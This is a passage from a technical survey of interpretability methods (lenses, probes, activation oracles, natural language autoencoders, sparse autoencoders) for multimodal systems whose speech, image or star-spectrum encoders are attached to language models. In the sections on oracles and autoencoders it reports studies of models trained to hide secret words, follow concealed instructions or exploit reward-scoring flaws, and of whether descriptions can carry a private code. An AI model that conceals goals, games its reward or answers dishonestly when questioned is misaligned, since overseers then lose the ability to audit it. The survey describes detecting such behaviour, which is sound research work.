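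Words can also pass by chance, especially in the fourth test. Qwen2-Audio's vectors for "vivez" ("live") returned nine tokens, including "v", "Ave", "ue" and several Chinese words, and the word passed because two of its four sounds were among them. A system with ten vectors per word has more chances to pass any of the tests than a system with one, so the verdicts are not strictly comparable between systems. A developer who repeats the procedure should also score each word against tokens from an unrelated sentence, to measure how many words pass by chance.

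### English meanings or English-looking sounds

Most of the nearest tokens were English, whatever the speaker's language. The English share was above 90 percent for every language in SALMONN and about as high in Phi-4-Multimodal. Qwen2-Audio also returned many Chinese tokens. The four tests accounted for at most about half of the words, and the fraction varied by system and language.

In the two systems with Whisper encoders, many of the deciphered words were translations or related words, even for languages that the complete system had not been trained on. Phi-4-Multimodal mostly gave pieces that resembled the sound of the spoken word. For example, it gave "es", "PO", "ce" and "base" for the French word "possible", and "desider", "tidal", "ir" and "ial" for the Italian "desiderio".

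Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the meanings are left over from Whisper's training in translation. That would explain the pattern, but the three systems also differ in their language models, adapters and training data. Testing the explanation would require two systems that differ only in whether the encoder was trained to translate.

For some speech adapters, the lookup returns tokens that match neither the meaning nor the sound of the speech. In *Bridging the Modality Gap*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined a speech recogniser built on WavLM, an encoder trained on recordings without transcripts. For "Tourism is becoming more popular in Burkina Faso", most of the nearest tokens were irrelevant, including "ManyToOne" and a long run of "instance". The recogniser still wrote "TEHRISAM IS BECOMING MORE POPULAR IN BERYNICA PASO", so most of the words had reached the language model.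 This is a single sentence, and the lookup used cosine similarity without subtracting an average vector, but it shows that unreadable nearest tokens are weak evidence that speech content was lost.

A probe can also fail to recover words that the vectors carry. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) trained probes to recover the transcript's characters from hidden states at different depths. At the start of the language model, the probe recovered about half of the characters in Qwen2-Audio but only 3 percent in Ultravox, another speech system, where the figure rose to 20 percent by the last layer. Ultravox's language model had no other source for the words, so the adapter vectors must have carried them in a form that this probe couldn't decode.

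Readings from the middle layers are often better, but they mix what the speaker said with what the model expects. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models that receive speech as a series of discrete units from a fixed list, without an adapter. They counted a spoken word as recovered if it was among the ten best candidates at any layer and any position within the word. In their best model, the logit lens recovered 62 percent of the words in synthesised sentences, contextual lookup 68 percent and linear probes 88 percent. But when the spoken input was "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the word "London" also became readable. A developer who finds an unexpected word in the middle layers should therefore look for it at the input before attributing it to the encoder.

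### What the speech adapters gain and lose

Ògúnrèmí and colleagues also trained probes to identify speech sounds and whole words before and after each adapter. To test whether the vectors capture meaning, they averaged the vectors in each sentence, measured how similar these averages were between sentences, and compared the results with human similarity ratings. The last column gives the rank correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

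| System | Stage | Speech sounds (%) | Words (%) | Agreement on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Whisper encoder | 84.3 | 52.9 | 0.47 |
| | Adapter | 69.7 | 38.8 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Encoder | 84.3 | 78.3 | 0.09 |
| | Adapter | 74.2 | 69.7 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Encoder | 30.8 | 12.3 | 0.21 |
| | Adapter | 32.4 | 32.3 | 0.54 |

SALMONN's adapter makes individual sounds harder to identify and sentence meaning easier to compare. Part of the loss comes from timing, since each of its vectors spans three or four speech sounds. Qwen2-Audio shows a similar loss, but its improvement in comparing meaning is too small to conclude much from. In Phi-4-Multimodal, the word probe improves from 12.3 to 32.3 percent, so the adapter must have made the words easier to decode with a linear probe.

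The four verdicts could mislead readers about how much sound information the vectors contain. In the table, Phi-4-Multimodal's speech sounds are the hardest to recover with a probe, even though its nearest tokens resemble sounds. SALMONN's nearest tokens resemble meanings, but a probe on the same vectors still identifies 70 percent of the sounds.

### Tracing a speech error

Suppose a speech system is given a recording of the French sentence and outputs that the man died on Sunday. The developer can first type the correct transcript into the same language model. If the answer is still "Sunday", the audio is probably not the cause of the error.

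Billa ran this kind of comparison on a large scale, between Ultravox and a pipeline in which Whisper wrote a transcript for the same language model. When both misclassified a news item, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. In 81 percent of these shared errors the transcript was correct, which suggests that the language model caused them.

If the typed transcript gives the right answer, the next step depends on how the adapter represents speech, which the developer can find out by running a few hundred recordings with known transcripts through the four tests. In a system that passes on meanings, the vectors for "Tuesday" and "Sunday" may be close together, so the search should focus on words of similar meaning. The developer would record sentences that differ only in the weekday and train a weekday probe on both sides of the adapter. For a name such as Osaka, a probe for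 speech sounds is more promising than any list of neighbouring words.

If a system that passes on sounds confuses "mardi" (Tuesday) with "dimanche" (Sunday), the fault probably lies after the encoder and adapter, because the words sound so different. A confusion between "mardi" and "mari" (husband) would be a better reason to suspect the encoder or adapter. The developer can then read the retrieved pieces aloud in order, across the boundaries between vectors, and repeat the test with pairs of words that differ in one sound.

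Misdiagnosing an error can lead to the wrong repair. When Ògúnrèmí and colleagues asked SALMONN to transcribe French, its word error rate was 92 percent and only 12 percent of its outputs were in French. But they found that outputs in the wrong language could be coherent translations, such as "no longer works" for "ne marche plus", so the high error rate doesn't necessarily mean the system couldn't understand the speech. Training the encoder on more French recordings might do little to stop the system from translating when asked to transcribe.

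Billa also tested whether a reading contains enough information to do the task. He used the logit lens to extract text from Ultravox's last layer and gave it to a separate copy of the same language model. Only about a third of the extracted tokens appeared in the transcript, but when classifying news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.94). When classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, kappa was only 0.14, and the copy's accuracy was 51 percent, against 84 percent for Ultravox. A few keywords can reveal a topic, but a review's verdict may depend on a single "not". A developer can use the same test to check whether a rough reading is good enough for a given decision.

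### What a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect transcript omits tone of voice, background noise and music. To look for these in the vectors, a developer needs recordings labelled for them, because the system's vocabulary may describe them poorly or not at all.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, connected five audio encoders in turn to one language model and probed each stage. On NSynth, a collection of musical notes, a probe on one Whisper encoder was 97 percent accurate, while the complete system's multiple-choice answers were 14 percent accurate. Across the non-speech tasks, probes were usually more accurate after the adapter than before it and stayed well above the written answers through the last layer. They then retrained only the part of the output layer that scores the answer letters, about 10,000 to 26,000 parameters per task. Accuracy rose by 30 to 42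 percentage points on average, depending on the encoder, which suggests that much of the error in this set-up came from turning the information into an answer.

Other properties fade earlier. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) compares neutral sentences spoken in a pained voice with recordings of people stating a pain rating. Probes can detect pain in the voice in the early encoder layers, but the signal weakens towards the language model, while pain stated in words becomes easier to detect. A system with this fault could transcribe a patient's words accurately but miss the pain in their voice. The audio property that matters needs its own probe, because neither result predicts what happens to a different property in a different system.

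Some properties have no natural categories, so the probe has to predict a number. Billa did this for pitch and loudness, and reported

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where y is the measured value, $\hat{y}$ the probe's estimate and $\bar{y}$ the average. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. At the start of Qwen2-Audio's language model, the scores were 0.92 for loudness and 0.63 for pitch. By the last layer, pitch had fallen to 0.48.

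### A star in eight vectors

*Talking with the Latents* (Kamai, Huertas-Company and colleagues, 2026) connected an encoder for star spectra to several language models. A spectrum records how much light a star gives off at each wavelength. The encoder was trained on about five million spectra, partly by predicting each star's temperature, surface gravity and metallicity (its content of elements heavier than helium). It turns a spectrum into one vector of 2,048 numbers, which a two-layer adapter converts into eight adapter vectors. Each adapter vector can depend on the whole spectrum, so an investigator can't match it to a particular wavelength.

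No token represents a temperature of 4,757 kelvin, and even a correct neighbouring token such as "hot" would give very little information about it. Kamai and colleagues therefore checked the system's written answers against catalogue values. They trained the system on 32,000 question-answer pairs, in which the questions were usually requests for a description of the star, with no data about it.

| System | Median error in temperature (K) | In surface gravity (dex) | In metallicity (dex) |
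|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's own predictions | 35.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Graft with Llama-8B | 26.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, given the spectrum as numbers and a plot | 357.7 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Gravity and metallicity are on logarithmic scales, and one dex is a factor of ten. Because the question contained no measurements, the accurate answers show that the eight vectors carried these three quantities. The graft also appeared to outperform its encoder, but this is less certain because the graft was tested on only 100 stars. Gemini had not been trained on this task, so its errors mainly show that a general model can't replace the encoder here.

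A second encoder predicted the same quantities about as well by itself, but when the researchers grafted it to Llama-8B, the temperature error was 162 kelvin. The encoder had the information, so the adapter or the language model failed to make it available.

Kamai and colleagues looked for the cause in the encoder vectors. They averaged the vectors of hot stars, subtracted the average for cool stars, and measured how far other stars lay along the resulting direction. They did the same for gravity and metallicity. Opposite groups separated clearly in the first encoder. In the second, the separation was weaker for temperature and not statistically significant for gravity or metallicity. The second encoder's information may therefore have been harder to extract with a simple adapter. But the encoders also differ in architecture, and the researchers did not probe the eight adapter vectors, which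 would have been the direct way to tell whether the fault lay in the adapter or the language model.

They also changed the first encoder's vector along such directions and observed the answer. For a star of 4,757 kelvin, the system originally gave 4,742 and classified it as a likely red giant. Pushing the vector one way along the dwarf-to-giant axis changed the answer to 3,912 kelvin, and pushing it the other way changed the answer to 6,672 kelvin and a main-sequence star. The language model clearly responds to this axis. Its explanations are less trustworthy than its numbers. In one altered answer, for example, it inferred a relatively old age from high metallicity, although metal-rich stars tend to be younger.

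### What replaces the word list

For this system, the first replacement is a probe that predicts a measured quantity, such as temperature. The developer reports the probe's median error in kelvin on stars held out from training. Errors in the encoder, the adapter and the written answer can all be measured in kelvin, so they are easy to compare.

With Llama-8B, the eight adapter vectors contain 32,768 numbers, more than the 32,000 training examples, so an unrestricted probe could memorise the labels. The adapter first reduces the encoder's vector to 512 numbers, and probing those instead avoids this problem. The eight vectors are linear combinations of the 512 numbers plus a constant, so a linear probe on the 512 numbers can find everything that a linear probe on the eight vectors could.

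Scientific data also require a stricter control than shuffled labels. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) compares probes on protein encoders with probes on random vectors and on an encoder with random weights. Even the encoder with random weights places similar sequences fairly close together, and related proteins often have similar functions. So a probe's accuracy is evidence that training helped only if it exceeds the accuracy of a probe on the random encoder.

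A developer can also build a reference set from domain text. For stars, the developer could run several hundred descriptions through the system's own language model, all identical except for the temperature at the end. If contextual lookup works, the temperature in the closest description should rise with the measured temperature. For proteins, the reference set could use descriptions of function from a curated database. *ProtSAE* (2025) takes a step toward this by linking directions in a protein encoder's vectors to terms from a biological ontology, a structured list of concepts. It studies the encoder alone, so its labels don't show what a language model would receive.

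The third option is to compare a vector with those of known samples. The developer stores the adapter vectors of stars or proteins that a laboratory has already measured, finds the ones closest to a new case, and reads their records. This method needs no words. But two samples may have similar vectors because they came from the same instrument or belong to the same protein family, even if they differ in the property of interest. The developer should check how well the neighbours' measurements predict those of held-out samples, and repeat the search with the encoder's vectors, since an adapter can change many of a sample's nearest neighbours.

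I found no test of what the adapter vectors carry in grafted systems that take in proteins, DNA, molecules or heart recordings, though one may exist. *Prot2Chat* (2025) describes a protein adapter with trained queries, like BLIP-2's, so its vectors don't correspond to particular amino acids. İnce, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models*, attached encoders for molecules, motion sensors, satellite images and galaxies using as few as 32 examples, and judged the results by the descriptions the systems wrote. But a good description of a molecule can depend heavily on what the language model had already learned about molecules in training. And while 32 labelled examples can be enough to train an adapter, they are far too few to establish with a probe what information its vectors carry.

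## Having a language model describe the vectors

A lens can return only texts in its reference set. A verbaliser is a language model trained or prompted to describe a vector in sentences. It can in principle express anything, including combinations such as "a green 9 on a white label", but it can also write a fluent sentence about something the vector doesn't contain. Researchers have tested most verbalisers on hidden states that a language model computed from text, so the results may not hold for adapter vectors.

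### Asking the system itself

The easiest way to get a description of the vectors is to ask the grafted system under investigation. A developer can show LLaVA-1.5 the VizWiz photograph again and ask it to list every digit. The picture comes before the question, so changing the question doesn't change the vectors at the image positions. If the system now reads an 8 that it had no way to guess, the digit must have reached the language model, and the error in the first run came later.

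A wrong or incomplete list is harder to interpret. The language model computes the list from the vectors, the new question and what it learned in training, so the list may not match the vectors. Tests on musical notes by Jo and colleagues showed that written answers can be far less accurate than a probe on the encoder. A plausible list can also be a guess, as the accuracy of many systems when tested without their pictures suggests. Even a correct list doesn't show what happened in the first run, because the processing at the word positions depends on the question.

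Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give two further reasons for caution about asking a model follow-up questions. They wanted to know whether a text model suspected that it was being tested. When asked afterwards, the model can draw conclusions from the whole conversation that it had not drawn when it first answered, and it may not answer honestly. They speculate that a verbaliser that receives only a single vector has less opportunity to add conclusions of its own.

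### Inserting a vector into a prompt

Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, use the language model itself as the verbaliser without training it. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, explain the procedure. The investigator saves a hidden state h from one run and writes a second prompt, such as a request for the meaning of "X" followed by the opening words of an answer. The investigator then puts f(h) where the embedding of "X" would go, and the model completes the sentence. In SelfIE,

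$$f(h) = \alpha h$$

where α is a number that the investigator picks by hand. Ramati and colleagues used the same kind of insertion to get descriptions of soft prompts.

An adapter vector is easy to insert because it was made to enter the model in place of a word. A hidden state from a middle layer wasn't made for this, so the result depends heavily on α. The best α differs between vectors, and most vectors work only within a narrow range of values. With a bad α, the model may still write a confident description unrelated to the vector, so the error is hard to notice.

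Pepper and colleagues therefore trained the conversion and left the language model frozen. Their simplest version is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where b is a trained vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 4,097 trained numbers. This small self-description adapter does the same job as the adapter in a grafted system. One set of training data came from 49,637 Wikipedia topics. For each topic, the researchers took a hidden state from the prompt "Tell me about [topic]", subtracted the average over all topics, and paired the result with written descriptions. They also used labelled directions from sparse autoencoders, which split vectors into learned components.

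For topics held out from training, each generated description was matched to the closest topic in a list of about 50,000. With a larger adapter that multiplies the vector h by a full matrix, the correct topic was the closest match 82.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.04 percent without training.

On the sparse-autoencoder directions, the vector b accounted for about 85 percent of the improvement in predicting the labels. Since b is the same for every input, it can't carry information specific to any of them. It probably moves vectors into a range that the early layers can process, and it may also lead the model to write in the style of the labels. Better label prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model is reading the vectors faithfully, and the topic search is a stronger test. The full matrix, with 16.8 million numbers, mostly memorised these labels. Its error was 0.64 on the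 training data and 1.74 on held-out data, compared with a held-out error of 1.79 for the version with 4,097 numbers.

In another test, the model completed sentences such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". It answered "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The trained adapter produced the unmentioned name for 455 of 500 such sentences, and the untrained method did so for 282. Both methods had many chances to produce the name because the test covered every layer and every word.

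### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about vectors taken from another model. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the input consists of the number of the source layer, one placeholder for each vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After its second layer, the oracle adds the vectors at the placeholders:

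$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's hidden state at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the vector under study. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model that produced the vectors.

Karvonen and colleagues describe the vectors as another type of input alongside text. The oracle is therefore built much like the grafted systems an auditor might use it to inspect. An auditor who trains one for LLaVA-1.5 also has to test whether this second system ignores its vectors, misreads them or guesses. The formula also rescales every vector to the length of $h_i$, so the oracle, like a cosine-based lens, can't detect differences in length.

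The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the vectors came from. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. In one set, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method with access to internal values. For models that followed a concealed instruction, the oracle scored 59 percent and the earlier method 52 percent. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle also equalled or beat the best text-only method, which had the model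 continue a sentence such as "The secret is". The researchers wrote two versions of each question and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

Critics had suggested that a verbaliser might only reconstruct the text behind the vectors. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with models that had learned invented biographies of 100 people. The prompt contained only a name, so the oracle could not find a person's favourite food by recovering the text. Oracles for the open models answered about 14 percent of such questions correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent. The models themselves got more than 80 percent right when asked directly, so reading the vectors was much less accurate than asking a model that would answer.

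Recovering the input would give an auditor of a grafted system most of what they want. The more serious problem is that the oracle guesses. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often answered wrongly and that they never trained it to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the questions shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points.

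Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found, in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, that training an oracle on vectors from the system under audit can make it less accurate. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to use a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it, and trained an oracle on the vectors of each copy. For copies that gave helpful hints and had trained only on this game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different hidden word were right 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same word were right 35 percent of the time. A linear probe could still find the word inside an oracle that failed to report it.

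The study covers five words and one model, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse any hint. The oracle probably fails because a word present in every training vector never helps it tell training examples apart, so it learns to leave the word out. Similarly, an oracle trained on adapter vectors from one hospital's scanner might fail to mention something that all the scans share. Auditors should test an oracle on content that was constant in its training data and compare it with an oracle trained on different data.

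### Descriptions that can rebuild the vector

The training of an activation oracle requires questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder, the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, requires only vectors and a starting set of descriptions. One language model, the verbaliser, receives a vector and writes a description. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the error

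$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)} \left[ \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 \right]$$

where h is the vector, z a description that the verbaliser AV samples for it, and AR(z) the reconstruction. The researchers scale every vector to the same length first, so this method discards length too. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

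with $\bar{h}$ as the average vector. It works like the R² for pitch and loudness.

Each training step updates both models. The reconstructor learns from pairs of descriptions and vectors. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each vector and learns by reinforcement to favour those from which the reconstructor can best rebuild the vector. Some early runs without any prior training ended in garbled text that the reconstructor could still use to rebuild the vectors well. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model reading a given text would be attending to. The FVE is usually between 0.3 and 0.4 after this stage, and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished autoencoders.

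The objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable, so the two models might develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. The reconstructor therefore seems to use the ordinary meaning of the words.

The best evidence that the descriptions are useful comes from an audit exercise. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the automatic scoring of its answers. AI agents with access to an autoencoder could identify this motive without seeing any of the target's training data, although autoencoders trained on a later layer did not reveal it. Agents with a sparse autoencoder did not reliably identify the motive.

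In another experiment, a user asked a model for odd numbers, but the model had been told that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one hidden state, turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's hidden state. The model then gave odd numbers more often. A similar edit, which replaced a rabbit with a mouse in a planned rhyme, worked only about half the time.

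### Whether a description reports the vector or a guess

The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it can confabulate, filling gaps with whatever usually goes with the content it has detected. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not name. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critical replication, reports that for Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for details.

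Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. They also deleted single claims and measured the reconstruction again. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. With images, agreement between neighbouring patches may be weaker evidence that a claim is true, because the encoder has already spread information between them, including any mistakes.

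The replication tested how much good reconstruction depends on true statements. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, starting one with Claude's normal summaries and the other with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. The finished autoencoders had FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68. But when Claude Opus 4.8 checked their claims against 1,000 texts, it judged 99.3 percent of the second autoencoder's claims to be false. Reinforcement learning also reduced the first autoencoder's share of true claims from 21 to 7.6 percent.

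Part of the explanation may be that each description usually ends by quoting the last word of the text, and that most of the FVE comes from this quotation. The false summaries almost always quoted that word correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. The experiment used a small, older model and only 20,000 documents, so the percentages may not apply to larger autoencoders. It does show that the FVE can be high even when the descriptions are almost entirely wrong.

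The same researchers added an irrelevant sentence, that Carthage must be destroyed, to every starting summary. It vanished from the descriptions within 100 training steps. Removing it improved the descriptions, but the same mechanism could also remove a relevant sentence. A statement that is true of every vector doesn't help the reconstructor, which can learn the common part without it. A reconstruction objective therefore doesn't reward the verbaliser for mentioning a fault that affects every adapter vector equally.

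### Identifying a vector and checking a claim about it

A description may be specific enough to pick out the right vector among hundreds and still contain false claims. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft dated October 2026, measured the two abilities separately. He used one published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and hidden states from real conversations with chatbots. For a candidate description c and a hidden state h, the score was

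$$s(c, h) = \cos(AR(c), h)$$

so the judge was the autoencoder's own reconstructor, with access to the real vector.

Each comparison paired the verbaliser's description of a hidden state with either a description of a hidden state from another conversation or an altered copy of the original description. To make the altered copies, a separate language model changed a claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", while keeping 96 to 98 percent of the original words. Another model then checked whether the meaning had changed. It had in only 48 percent of the copies meant to have one false claim, and the main result uses only copies that passed this check. As a control, Denamganaï replaced single words mechanically, without making sure that this created a false claim.

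| Competing description | Comparisons won by the original (%) |
|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 100 (320 of 320) |
| Same description with one false claim | 60.2 |
| Same description with one word replaced mechanically | 48.0 to 50.9 |

The 60.2 percent comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 points. It is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50 percent expected by chance, too little to rule out luck. On average, a false claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real vector by only 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Substituting the description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

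Denamganaï attributes the gap to the training objective, which never requires a description to exclude a false alternative. Foreign wording is an unlikely cause, because when the separate model reworded whole descriptions without changing their meaning, the median effect was only 2.1 percent of the distance to another conversation's description.

The weakest point of the experiment is its assumption that the original description is true. If the verbaliser had invented a claim, the experiment compared two false statements, and a tie would be the right result. If half of the claims were already false before they were changed, and the reconstructor chose at random in those cases, an overall rate of 60.2 percent would mean that it chose correctly about 70 percent of the time when one of the two claims was true. That would be little help to an auditor, because half the claims would still be false.

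The scores also come from a model rather than a person. Denamganaï argues that the reconstructor should do better than a human reader because it trained with the verbaliser and can compare each candidate with the real vector. He acknowledges that a human reader might still get more information from a description. All the false claims were about the content of the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it. The draft therefore doesn't show how well descriptions distinguish true from false claims about a model's plans or reasons, which can't be checked that way.

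### Changes to the training

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved the method in several ways. Their verbaliser for Qwen3-8B receives hidden states from 28 layers instead of one, and a weighted average of hidden states from earlier positions. In the last 50 training steps, another model rewards claims that it can verify in the text and penalises false ones. This substantially increased the accuracy of verifiable claims. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false.

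They also tested whether descriptions can contain information that a model can't state itself. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of 32 wordings, it was more accurate when given descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states than when given the original text. This is the clearest evidence that using a verbaliser can sometimes work better than asking the system directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. But a stronger model given the original input can provide only information that the input contains, and a developer tracing an error needs to know what reached the weaker model.

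Every test score rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing the methods behind mathematical answers and the period of a book, even though the reconstruction kept improving. None of the changes improved results on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. A developer who wants to know whether a digit caused an answer would have to change the vectors and run the system again.

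### Image vectors and new adapters

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) presents an activation oracle for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in 28 steps. The oracle receives the generator's internal vectors after a given step and answers questions about the finished picture.

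The generator's vectors have a different width from those of the oracle's language model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the researchers had to train a new projection module, which combines the whole grid of image vectors, typically around 1,024, into 64 vectors. They ran the generator on 500,000 prompts and had another model write five questions and answers for each picture, about 2.5 million pairs in total. Three of the five questions concerned details that the prompt left open, such as the colour of a letter, so the oracle could not answer them by recovering the prompt.

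The oracle did better than the same model given no vectors or vectors from other pictures, so its answers depended on the vectors of the picture it was asked about. It also beat a general vision-language model that looked at the half-finished pictures, especially after only six steps, but the oracle had the advantage of training on such questions. Placement and lighting were readable early, while textures, clothing and colours became much more readable later.

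These vectors belong to a network that produces pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how well an oracle would read what an encoder passes to a language model, but it does give an idea of the work involved in building one. A developer who wants an oracle for adapter vectors needs pictures, their saved vectors, and questions with answers that people or another model have checked against the pictures. Saving the vectors takes one run per picture, so most of the work is probably in the answers. The projection module may also obscure small details. If it combines 16 patches into one vector, a digit that covers three of them shares that vector with whatever is in the other thirteen.

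A natural language autoencoder would need more computation. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 GPU-hours. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing all 576 adapter vectors of one photograph would take about 288,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing needed fewer descriptions for text because they averaged neighbouring hidden states before describing them. Averaging helped reveal content spread over a long passage but hid content concentrated at one position, so in a photograph it would work better for describing the general scene than for identifying a single digit.

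Small changes to the language model may not require a new verbaliser. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied published autoencoders to lightly fine-tuned versions of four models. The quality of the reconstruction dropped noticeably only for the largest. To measure how far fine-tuning had moved the vectors, they used

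$$\mathrm{ActShift} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(h_{new}, h_{old})}{\sigma^2}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two versions' vectors for the same input, after scaling to a common length, and σ² is the usual spread of the original vectors around their average. At 0, nothing has moved. At 1, the change is as large as that spread.

A developer who has retrained an adapter could calculate the same ratio from a few hundred photographs. A high value would be a warning that the old verbaliser is now describing vectors unlike those it learned from, probably as fluently as before. A low value wouldn't be enough to approve the verbaliser, since a small movement in the vectors could still matter for a detail such as a digit. The developer should repeat the accuracy tests in either case. If the verbaliser fails them, the developer has to save new vectors and retrain it, but can reuse the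 pictures and verified answers.

### A check against matched false descriptions

For the misread 8, the developer needs to know whether a verbaliser can tell one digit from another. They can test this with closely matched false descriptions before relying on the verbaliser's account of the photograph.

1. Collect about 400 photographs of known digits that the verbaliser has not trained on, and save the vectors at the patches that show them.
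2. For each photograph, write a description with the correct digit and a copy in which only the digit differs. Take the correct digit from the photograph, never from the verbaliser's own output. Use each digit equally often in the true and the false versions, so that a preference for common digits can't raise the score.
3. With an autoencoder, count which version gives the reconstruction closer to the saved vector. With an oracle, ask it to choose between the two digits, and repeat the question with the digits in the opposite order.
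4. Calculate the share p of photographs for which the true version wins, and its standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 400 photographs the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a result of 60 percent would be about four standard errors above chance.
5. Repeat the test with each photograph's vectors replaced by those of a photograph with another, randomly chosen digit. The share should fall to about 50 percent. If it doesn't, the verbaliser is using something other than the vectors.
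6. Have the verbaliser describe each vector freely. Give the description to a person who has not seen the photograph, and ask which of the two digits it supports. A reconstructor may detect a difference that the written description doesn't convey.

The developer should also measure how often the verbaliser's descriptions pick out the right photograph from the whole collection. If they nearly always do, but the true digit wins only about half of its comparisons, the verbaliser can still help show that the vectors came from a label with numbers on it. The developer would have to go back to a digit probe to find out whether the vectors encode the 8.

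## Splitting vectors into features and testing them by intervention

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, which makes its description more constrained than a verbaliser's. Researchers call these directions features and try to name each one. Because a feature is itself a vector, they can test its name by adding the feature to a hidden state or removing it, then checking whether the system's answer changes as expected.

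### A vector as a sum of a few directions

For a vector h, the autoencoder computes the approximation

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

where b is a trained vector that stays the same for every input, the $d_j$ are the m directions in the dictionary, and $z_j$ is the weight of direction j. Each weight comes from

$$z_j = \max(0,\; w_j \cdot h + c_j)$$

with trained values for $w_j$ and $c_j$, so a direction with a negative score drops out of the sum. Training minimises

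$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\right]$$

The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. Some versions, such as TopK, instead keep only a fixed number of the largest weights.

The dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained one with 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model whose hidden states have 2,304 numbers. Each vector activated 80 to 320 directions, depending on the setting. Training took about 12 hours on one A100 processor.

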